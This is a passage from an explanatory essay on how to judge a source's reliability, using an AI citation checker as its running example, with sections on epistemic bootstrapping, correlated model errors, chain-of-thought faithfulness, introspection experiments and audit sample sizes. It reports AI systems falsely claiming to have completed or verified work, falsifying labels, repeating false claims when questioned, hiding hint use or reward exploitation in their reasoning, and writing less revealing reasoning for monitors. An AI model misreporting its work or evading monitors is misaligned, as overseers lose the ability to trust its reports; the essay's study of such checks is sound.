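In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that this problem affects any theory that lets a source give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. She can collect truths from the source and then use them to show how reliable it is, which makes knowledge of its reliability much too easy to get. An evidentialist who counts the label "genuine" as evidence, without first asking for evidence that the labels are accurate, lets the lawyer bootstrap just as a reliabilist does.

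Theories on which a person learns nothing from a source until she knows it is reliable are the obvious remedy, but James van Cleve argued in 2003 that they seem to lead to wide-ranging scepticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The reasoning goes back to the ancient sceptics. To know that her eyesight is reliable, a person must know that some of the things she has seen are true. She can't learn this by looking, because under this rule she can't learn anything from her eyesight until she has shown that it is reliable. The same rule applies to touch and memory. Since she has a limited number of sources, she must eventually rely on one that she hasn't yet shown to be reliable.

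Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, uses an example to show how hard it is to check a source as basic as the senses without relying on it. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person could go and look, but she would be using sense perception too. She could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph. An argument that sense perception has a good record therefore takes its premises from sense perception. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, because anyone who accepts the premises is already trusting her senses in practice. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion isn't among the premises.

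Alston thinks that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, a long run of correct sightings can justify them in believing that their eyes are reliable. The argument can't persuade someone who seriously doubts her eyes, since she would doubt the sightings too. In later work, Alston added that crystal-ball gazing, if it were reliable, could prove itself by its record in the same way. Arguments of this form therefore don't help anyone separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, which is what a lawyer choosing between two vendors needs to do.

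The lawyer also knows from the start that AI systems have invented cases. This knowledge is a defeater, a reason to doubt the system, and it applies to every label in her record because she compiled it by trusting the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person can't remove a doubt about a source by using beliefs that the doubt has already undermined.

Van Cleve's argument is a good reason to tolerate some circularity when there is no alternative. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. Eyesight, memory and reasoning may well be basic. Fuel gauges and citation checkers are not, because a driver can check the fuel level with a dipstick and a lawyer can look up the citations in a law library. It is therefore consistent to let people trust their eyes without proof while asking for proof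 that software is reliable.

Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, argues that reliabilists can give up bootstrapping without losing their main reply to scepticism. A sceptic who claims that nobody has justified beliefs about the world usually assumes that justification requires evidence that no sceptical scenario is real. Reliabilists deny this. They would need a circular argument only against a different sceptic, who grants that people may have justified beliefs but denies that they are justified in thinking so. Briesen considers the reply to the first sceptic good enough. It may be for a philosopher, but a vendor who has to show that his system is reliable is in the position of someone answering the second sceptic.

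### Investigations that cannot fail

If trusting a source without prior proof is sometimes acceptable, Roxanne's mistake must be more specific. One diagnosis is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge, because she was going to conclude that it was right whatever it read.

Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and illustrates it with a story. A king has heard an untrustworthy rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The jester will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death. The rumour is true, and so is every story. It would be absurd to say that the king now has good reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard similar stories if it were false.

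Titelbaum's definition has three conditions. An investigation of a claim is no-lose if:

- the investigator is not justified in believing the claim beforehand;
- she knows beforehand that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false;
- she knows beforehand that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would make this combination impossible, except in some odd cases, such as those involving memory loss. He traces the underlying idea to Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable only if some result could refute it, and before Popper to Francis Bacon. For a test to be severe, a false claim must also be likely to fail it.

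A vendor can easily put himself in the king's position. Suppose he gives the language model standing instructions to end every ruling with a statement that it checked the citation against a database. The statement will then appear whether or not the system opened the database, so 10,000 such statements are no better evidence than the jester's stories, even if every one is true.

Titelbaum admits that this diagnosis has serious consequences for reliabilists. He suggests that a theory that avoids both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is also justified, or externalism, which is central to reliabilism.

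### Epistemic feedback

In 2010 Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different diagnosis, which compares two probabilities. Suppose someone starts from premises *p*₁ to *pₙ*, infers intermediate conclusions *l*₁ to *lₙ* from them, and then infers a final conclusion *c*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, there is epistemic feedback when

P(*c* | *l*₁, …, *lₙ*) > P(*c* | *p*₁, …, *pₙ*)

The intermediate conclusions support the final one better than the original evidence does. Reasoning can extract what is in the evidence but can't add new evidence.

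For Roxanne, the premises are the gauge readings. The intermediate conclusions have to include the matches between gauge and tank, because the level of the tank by itself has no bearing on the gauge. Suppose that the gauge has four possible readings and that a broken one shows a reading at random, so that it is right a quarter of the time. Suppose also that Roxanne's brother uses and refills the car unpredictably, so the pattern of readings gives nothing away. If she starts out thinking it 50% likely that the gauge is reliable, ten real matches would make this almost certain:

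0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰) ≈ 0.999999

Ten readings by themselves leave the probability at 0.5. It appeared to rise only because she treated the matches as observations, when she had inferred them from the readings.

This also answers one of Vogel's objections to the natural reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, since it approves bad gauges as readily as good ones. Vogel asked how a process could be unreliable if every step in it was reliable. Briesen explains that, on Weisberg's account, the fault enters at the last step, when Roxanne generalizes from conclusions that feedback has inflated. Vogel also objected that nothing picks out "bootstrapping" as the relevant type for her reasoning. Briesen replies that this is the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway. Weisberg's rule has critics too, including Douven and Kelp in *Proper bootstrapping*.

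### What an assurance is worth

Bayes' theorem measures how much a system's assurance about itself should change anyone's mind. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds after the assurance = odds before × P(assurance | reliable) / P(assurance | unreliable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a reliable system and an unreliable one would both print "my rulings are reliable", the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and the odds don't change. A lawyer who thought the system was 50% likely to be reliable should still think that, however many times it repeats the sentence.

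The ratio needn't be exactly 1. Suppose 99% of reliable systems would give the assurance and only 90% of unreliable ones would. The ratio is then 1.1, and the assurance should raise the lawyer's confidence that the system is reliable from 50% to about 52%. If the system didn't give the assurance, the ratio would be 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and her confidence should fall to about 9%. A system's admission that it is unreliable can therefore be much more informative than its assurance that it is reliable. The real percentages depend on how accurate models' self-reports are, which researchers have begun to measure.

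Some philosophers place a related condition on knowledge, called sensitivity. As Beddor defines it, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it by the same method in the closest situations where it is false. A belief that rests on a printed assurance fails this condition, because the assurance would have appeared even if the claim were false. The condition is unpopular, partly because it also seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge based on induction. The likelihood ratio keeps what is right about the condition but allows for degrees, since evidence can favour a claim strongly, slightly or not at all.

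### Ten thousand checks, repeated

Suppose the vendor runs the same 10,000 citations through the system again, which looks more like a test. The system gives the same label as before in 9,900 cases, so he advertises "99% self-consistency".

A system that is right 95% of the time could produce this result, and so could one that is right only 70% of the time:

| | 95% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
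| Right both times | 9,450 | 6,950 |
| Wrong both times | 450 | 2,950 |
| Right once and wrong once | 100 | 100 |
| Same label both times | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The less accurate system's database might be missing thousands of rulings. It would then label those genuine cases "fabricated" on both Monday and Tuesday. If both systems are equally likely to give the same answer on both days 9,900 times, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result gives the lawyer no reason to think she has the more accurate one.

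Cohen makes a similar point about eyesight in a later paper. If red things always looked green to someone, he would probably never discover the defect by looking at things to test his colour vision.

Repeated runs can still expose some errors, because not all errors are systematic. If errors fell at random and independently on each run, a system with accuracy *a* would give the same answer on two runs in *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of cases. That is about 9,050 times out of 10,000 for the 95% system and 5,800 for the 70% one. An agreement of 9,900 therefore rules out random errors at either of those rates, so the system either makes very few errors or repeats most of the ones it makes.

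In 1999, Goldman used the difference between random and systematic errors to argue that people may know their vision is reliable. If vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. The reply is that vision might be systematically unreliable instead, in which case they wouldn't notice. For the citation system, systematic error is the serious possibility, because gaps in a database and mistakes a model learned in training stay the same from one use to the next.

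Repeating the run also gives an upper bound on the system's accuracy. There are only two labels, so whenever the runs disagree, one of them is wrong. A hundred disagreements mean at least 100 errors across the two runs, or 50 per run on average, so the system's average accuracy is at most 99.5%. With 4,200 disagreements, it would be at most 79%. But agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both runs could be wrong every time they agree. The vendor's result therefore reasonably addresses a customer's worry that the software is guessing, but not a worry about the database.

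### When a second check adds something

Titelbaum complains that philosophers tell Roxanne to make an "independent" check without explaining what would make it independent. For the lawyer's purposes, a second check is independent if, among citations of the same kind, it is no more likely to be wrong about those the first check got wrong than about the others. A dipstick is independent of the dashboard gauge because a stuck needle doesn't affect it.

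The original record, in which 190 of the system's 680 flags were right (28%) and 490 were false alarms, shows how much this matters. Suppose a second checker examines all 10,000 citations. Like the first, it catches 95% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 490 genuine citations. What a double flag is worth depends on how many of the two checkers' false alarms are the same:

| Share of the first checker's false alarms that the second repeats | Citations flagged by both | Of these, really fabricated |
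|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | about 205 | 88% |
| 50% | about 426 | 42% |
| 95% | about 646 | 28% |

The second checker is 95% accurate in all three rows. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, its flag turns a weak suspicion into a fairly strong case, but if it repeats nearly all the first checker's false alarms, its flag gives the lawyer almost no new evidence.

A system can usefully check its own output if the second check uses a different method and different data from the first. For example, a language model might label a citation as real or invented from memory, and the software might then look up the docket number in the court's own records. The lookup can expose the model's mistakes because it will usually return a different result for a real ruling than for an invented one. If the software instead asks the model "Are you sure?", the second answer comes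 from the same weights and training data as the first.

### Errors that models share

Developers often have one language model grade another, which is convenient because no person has to read the outputs. How independent this check is depends on how much the models' errors overlap, which several researchers have tried to measure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. This way, two good models don't appear similar merely because they both get most questions right. The overlap was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. A developer who replaces a mediocre grader with a better one may therefore get fewer grading errors, but a larger share of them may match the errors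 of the model being graded. However, the measure treats all wrong answers alike, and accurate models may share errors partly because they prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

That measure would not work for the citation system, because with only two labels, two checkers that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. A useful measure would compare how often both checkers are wrong with how often two independent checkers would both be wrong.

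In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes/no items about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. If the models were equally accurate, the items equally hard and the errors independent, each model would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce this many unanimous errors (0.49⁴ ≈ 0.057). Some items are certainly harder than others, which would make shared errors more common even if the models had no common flaw. Whatever the cause, someone who took unanimity as proof would have been wrong on those 172 items.

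Forecasts allow a finer measurement, because a forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose answers might have been in the training data. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 equally good independent forecasts.

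The same study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is not direct. Part of the correlation also comes from the events themselves, since a real surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Surprises can't explain a citation checker's errors, because whether a ruling exists is already settled when the system looks for it.

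*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined models as graders rather than as answerers of questions, which is closer to what a vendor would do. It compared how general language models and specialized products called decision models judged work against a written rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with the reference labels. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, even at a high-effort setting. Switching to each vendor's more expensive model did not remove the correlation. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different underlying model, also showed correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded ratings.

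The cause is uncertain. The judges may all read rubrics too literally, have learned similar habits in training, or avoid giving top marks. Raters also disagreed about some of the work, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an unclear rubric. The study included only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a grader of a different kind, from a different company, will make different mistakes.

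A vendor who wants to use a second model as a checker can measure how much its errors overlap with the first model's. The vendor needs a sample of citations that somebody has looked up in court records without help from either model. The vendor can then count how many of the first model's false alarms and missed fabrications the second one repeats, and use that figure to work out how much evidence their agreement provides about citations nobody has looked up.

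## How accurate are AI systems' reports about their own processes?

Instead of buying a second checker, a vendor might ask the first system how it reached its ruling. The reply is a process claim, a statement about how a system produced an output. Examples include "I checked this citation against a database" and "I am 99% certain". How much to trust such a claim depends on how often claims of that kind are true, which depends partly on what the system could have learned about itself.

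### What a system has to go on

A language model has three possible sources of information about its own workings. Its weights hold what it learned in training. Its context is the text it is working from, including the vendor's standing instructions, the user's messages, its own output so far and any tool results. Its activations are the temporary values it computes while producing each new piece of text.

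| Claim about | What the system has to go on | What it may only be repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Its training | The effects of training on its weights, but no record of the training itself | Descriptions in its training text or prompt |
| The model and settings now running | Usually nothing beyond the prompt | A name or version that somebody wrote there |
| Its actions in this session | Tool calls and results still in its context | A statement the vendor told it to print |
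| The reasoning behind an answer | Its written reasoning and, to a limited extent, its activations | Textbook accounts of how to reach such an answer |
| The chance that an answer is right | Signs of uncertainty in its activations and output probabilities | Stock phrases of confidence |

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts a self-report as grounded only if it depends causally on the thing it describes. A model might correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to output those words. That report is accurate but ungrounded, because the model did not inspect its own architecture to produce it.

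Most claims about training are like this, but a model can sometimes report the effects of its training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe that tendency when asked. The citation system might similarly report that it tends to flag state trial-court rulings, but it couldn't report that its developer had tuned it on the same 10,000 citations used to test it unless someone had put that in its prompt or training text.

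Claims about the current model and settings are even weaker. If the vendor's instructions identify the model as version 3, and the vendor replaces the weights without updating those instructions, the system will probably keep printing "version 3". The temperature setting takes effect after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has no direct access to it. Outsiders can also have difficulty knowing which version is running. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial service, and lists a possible model update among the reasons his results differ from earlier ones.

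### Reports of actions

An AI system is best placed to report on its actions, because the tool calls and their results are normally in its context, but it can still get them wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of such reports by Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks and counted misleading statements in their final messages, such as false reports that they had completed an action, verified their work or left something running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate of misleading statements was four times Astra's.

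Another test is closer to the example of the citation system's statement about its database. OpenAI set a task that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra.

These are large improvements, but users can't work out from a ratio how often the better model misreports, since a fourfold drop could be from 4% to 1% or from 80% to 20%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonest reports, and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such reports in its own products. It doesn't expect the coding rates to match those in ordinary use.

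Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task that required labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or did not correct them, so asking again is a poor safeguard. In 50.6% of samples at the highest effort across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this, and because Apollo had only three days for testing, it does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

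### Stated reasoning

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They cannot read those factors directly from the model, so they introduce one themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Young describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had affected the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

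Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Three of the hints were that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation, and that someone had taken it from the answer key without authorization. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. According to the language model he used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and the number of parameters a model uses at a time explained very little of the difference.

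In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure of 39%. The two results don't conflict, because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a different set of cues and found that R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. The 2025 figures of 25% and 39% therefore apply to two models given particular hints, and it is a mistake to quote either as the general rate at which AI systems disclose their reasons.

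How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key 79.4% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over several kinds of hint can therefore be high even if a model hardly ever mentions one of them.

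The measured disclosure rate also depends on the scoring method. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. An auditor who reports a single disclosure rate should say what counted as disclosure.

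Users often see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The evidence doesn't establish his suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the reason for the omission, the lawyer still lacks the missing information.

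Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Young did not repeat that part of the work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

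### Explanations after the fact

If a model has not written down its reasoning, a user can only ask it to explain itself afterwards, and that explanation can be wrong. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

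The explanation describes a correct way to add, but the model didn't use that method. It had learned to add from one set of training examples and to explain addition from another, and nothing forced the two to match. The example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation while misreporting how it got the answer. A reader who checked only the arithmetic wouldn't discover this. Because the example is one sum on one older model, it doesn't give an error rate for explanations.

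Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found mismatches in both directions between how well a model acts and how well it explains. In compiler optimization, where a model can observe little of what determines a program's speed, its changes often worked although its account of why was wrong. In tuning the settings of a machine-learning system, where it could observe more, its diagnoses were often right but its changes failed. The success rate for actions was 31 percentage points higher than for explanations in the first task and 30 points lower in the second. This evidence comes from only two tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between them is wide, from 33 to 91 points. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an answer by the quality of its explanation, or an explanation by whether the answer works.

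### A less informative chain of thought

The newest evidence on written reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, though the system card also reports a decline on its standard evaluations. Astra can also do more than earlier models without written reasoning, so a complete record of what it wrote may cover less of what it did.

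OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour, most of it minor, such as overstating confidence or success. The monitor gave lower-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The tests of final messages are less affected, because a false claim to have finished a task is wrong whatever the reasoning contains.

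### Can a model notice its own internal states?

To test whether a model's reports ever draw on its activations, a researcher has to know what those activations represent. In 2025 experiments on introspection, Anthropic researchers therefore added a known concept to a model's activations. For example, they recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text, which left a pattern representing something like "all caps". They added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

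With the injection at the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the concept and named it about 20% of the time. When the researchers injected nothing, the Claude models available to the public gave no false reports in 100 trials. A "yes" in this test is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is weak. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance that one was present after a "no" is

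(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

which is barely below the 50% that someone would have assumed without asking. An auditor should give similarly little weight to a system's report that it noticed nothing unusual.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They too found no false reports in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without detecting what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word.

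Their extra controls raise the further doubt that an injection may itself cause false answers. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to report the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that setting, so some detection seems genuine. In many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. The 20% figure still stands for the two Claude models. The record of zero false reports is less reassuring than it looks, because trials without an injection can't reveal false answers that an injection causes.

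Another of Anthropic's experiments tested reports about past outputs. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model reported that the word was an accident. When the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it reported that the word was intended. The model had not produced the word in either case. Its report depended on its internal state, as a grounded report should, but altering that state made the report false.

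Training also affects these abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models played the assistant character they are trained to adopt. They attribute this detection ability largely to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A vendor who retrains a model to answer in a different style could therefore change how accurate its self-reports are, even if the model answers legal questions as well as before.

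In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offered a possible account of which internal states a model can report. Anthropic describes a set of patterns in Claude, called the J-space, that the model can use flexibly for many purposes. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, Claude can use it to name the capital or the currency. But the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts. When researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. If the states a model can report are mostly in this space, its self-reports leave out much of its processing. Recognizing a case name from memory resembles recalling a simple fact, so the citation system might be able to report little about how it made a ruling that way.

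### Stated confidence

A claim about how likely an answer is to be right is easier to score than the others, because it needs no view of the model's internals. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p* it uses. Of the answers it marks as 80% certain, 80% should be right.

Young cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict to some extent whether they will answer a question correctly. This information may not reach the user. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a model from the GPT-4 generation assess political statements that journalists had already fact-checked. They found only a weak relationship between the model's internal certainty and how assertive its explanations sounded. Its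 wording was often emphatic even when its certainty was low.

Those results are too old to describe the models of 2026, so an auditor would have to measure calibration again. The difference between a model's internal certainty and its wording still matters, because a lawyer who reads "this case is clearly fabricated" sees only the wording.

A system can also be well calibrated without being informative. If the citation system printed "95%" beside every ruling, it would be perfectly calibrated on its record, but the lawyer would see the same number beside both labels. A system that printed 28% beside "fabricated" and 99.9% beside "genuine" would be just as well calibrated and much more informative. Its Brier score would be better, at about 0.015 compared with 0.0475 for the first system.

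### Why partial accuracy is not enough

Self-reports don't have to be perfect to be useful. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative to a monitor even if it isn't fully faithful. They are right, and the citation system shows how much could be gained from imperfect reports.

Suppose the system's 98% accuracy on the 9,000 federal citations came from searching its database, and its 68% on the 1,000 state ones from answering from memory. Suppose also that the vendor has removed the instruction to print the same line every time. The system now reports after each ruling whether it searched. It always reports a real search correctly, but it mentions only some of the missing ones, and whether it does so is unrelated to whether the ruling is right. The lawyer looks up every citation for which it reports no search:

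| Share of missing searches it reports | False claims to have searched | Rulings correct when it claims a search | Errors she catches, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 of 9,000 | 98.0% | 320 |
| 70% | 300 of 9,300 | 97.0% | 224 |
| 25% | 750 of 9,750 | 95.7% | 80 |
| 0% | 1,000 of 10,000 | 95.0% | 0 |

The middle rows use Young's average and the 2025 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only as illustrations, since both measured mentions of hints. At 70%, the reports are imperfect but still very useful, because she catches 224 errors by looking up 700 citations. At 25% she catches 80, and at 0% the reports are worthless.

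These systems look much alike to her. Each claims to have searched in at least 90% of cases, and most of those claims are true. In the second row, 96 wrong rulings come with a false claim to have searched, and in the third row 240 do. She can't tell how much to rely on the claim unless somebody has measured how often the system makes it falsely.

She also needs to know how often the system skips searches. If it had skipped the search for half of the 10,000 citations and still reported 70% of those omissions, 1,500 of its 6,500 claims to have searched would be false. That is 23%, compared with 3% before.

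An auditor could measure the error rate by adapting OpenAI's test with the missing search tool. She could disable the database for a random sample of citations, change nothing else, and count how often the system still claimed to have searched. She would need separate trials for searches that return nothing or time out, because a model that reliably reports a missing tool may not report an empty result. To find out how often each kind of failure happens in normal use, she would need a log that the model does not write.

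## How much testing does it take to show that a process is reliable?

An auditor who wants to know how often the citation system is right, or how often it claims to have run a search that it didn't, can't examine every case. She has to decide how many cases to test and draw them at random from the range she fixed in advance.

### Error-free trials

Suppose every verdict in her sample turns out to be correct. A process with reliability *r* gets through *n* independent trials without an error with probability *r*ⁿ. A system that is right 95% of the time would get through ten about 60% of the time, so ten correct verdicts are weak evidence that a system does better than that. She needs a sample long enough that a system at or below the claimed reliability would rarely survive it. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, and statisticians then speak of 95% confidence:

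*r*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

| Claimed reliability | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the claim allows. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore requires about ten times as many trials.

Failing such a test proves much less than passing it. A system that is right 97.5% of the time makes half the errors that a 95% claim allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 59 trials without an error. An auditor who expects a few errors can allow for them by running more trials. To support a claim of 95% reliability, she needs 93 trials if she allows one error, 124 for two, and 153 for three.

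The auditor has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose she plans 59 trials, finds one error, and extends the sample to 93 in the hope of finding no more. A system that is right exactly 95% of the time now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

### An interval for the citation system

The vendor claims 95% accuracy. The auditor draws 400 of the system's verdicts at random, looks up each citation in court records, and finds 24 errors. The sample accuracy is 376 / 400, or 94%. To allow for the luck of the draw she can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true figure about 95% of the time. A good choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the sample accuracy, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96:

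(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of 91.2% to 95.9%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar answer here, but it wrongly gives a margin of zero after 59 trials without an error.

The result is consistent with the vendor's claim, since a system that is right 95% of the time would make 24 or more errors in about one such sample in five. But it doesn't confirm the claim. The sample supports an accuracy of at least 90%, but it is too small to distinguish 92% from 95%. To measure accuracy to within one percentage point, the auditor would need a sample of about 1,800.

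Accuracy figures for each label are even less precise. The system labels 6.8% of citations "fabricated", so a random sample of 400 verdicts would include only about 27 of those labels. If 8 of the 27 were correct, the interval for that label would run from 16% to 48%. She would do better to draw 200 verdicts of each kind. If 56 of the 200 "fabricated" labels were correct, the interval would be 22% to 35%. She could still estimate the overall accuracy by weighting the two results by how often each label occurs.

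### Clustered questions and reused tests

These calculations assume that an error on one citation makes an error on the next no more likely. If the 400 citations came from 40 briefs with ten citations each, that would probably be false, because a brief about one state's law cites the same few courts again and again. When questions come in groups of *m* and errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the sample is worth roughly

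*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the 400 citations are worth about 108, and the interval widens to between 88% and 97%. The auditor could no longer even claim that the system is right at least 90% of the time. Drawing one citation from each of 400 briefs would avoid the problem.

Reusing a test causes a different error, which a larger sample of the same kind doesn't reveal. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the system, each really 93% accurate, and runs them all on the same 400 citations. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would average about 95.4% by luck. Versions of one product share many errors, so the effect of luck would usually be smaller. Tuning the system to the test can inflate the score more. If engineers went through the 24 errors and added the missing rulings to the database, the system might score 100%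 on those 400 citations and hardly improve on any others. An auditor therefore needs a sample that the developer hasn't seen, and a new one once the developer has seen the results.

### Severe tests

Severe testing is the philosopher Deborah Mayo's general account of when passing a test is evidence for a claim. A claim passes a severe test if the results fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes the minimal version of her principle, which is that agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence for the claim if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in it.

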